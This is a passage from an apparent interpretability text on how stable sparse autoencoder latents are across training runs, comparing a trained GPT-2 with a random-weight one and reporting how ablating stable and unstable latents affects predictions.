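Agreement between runs separates a trained model from one with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, a far smaller share of latents was stable than in the trained model, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. In the trained GPT-2, deleting unstable latents did little damage to the model's predictions. The effect was much smaller than that of deleting stable latents, even when four times as many unstable ones were removed to allow for their lower firing rate.

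*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test of their effect on the network's output. For a feature like C, this test has to delete the whole group of latents, because single latents from two correct runs can have different effects.
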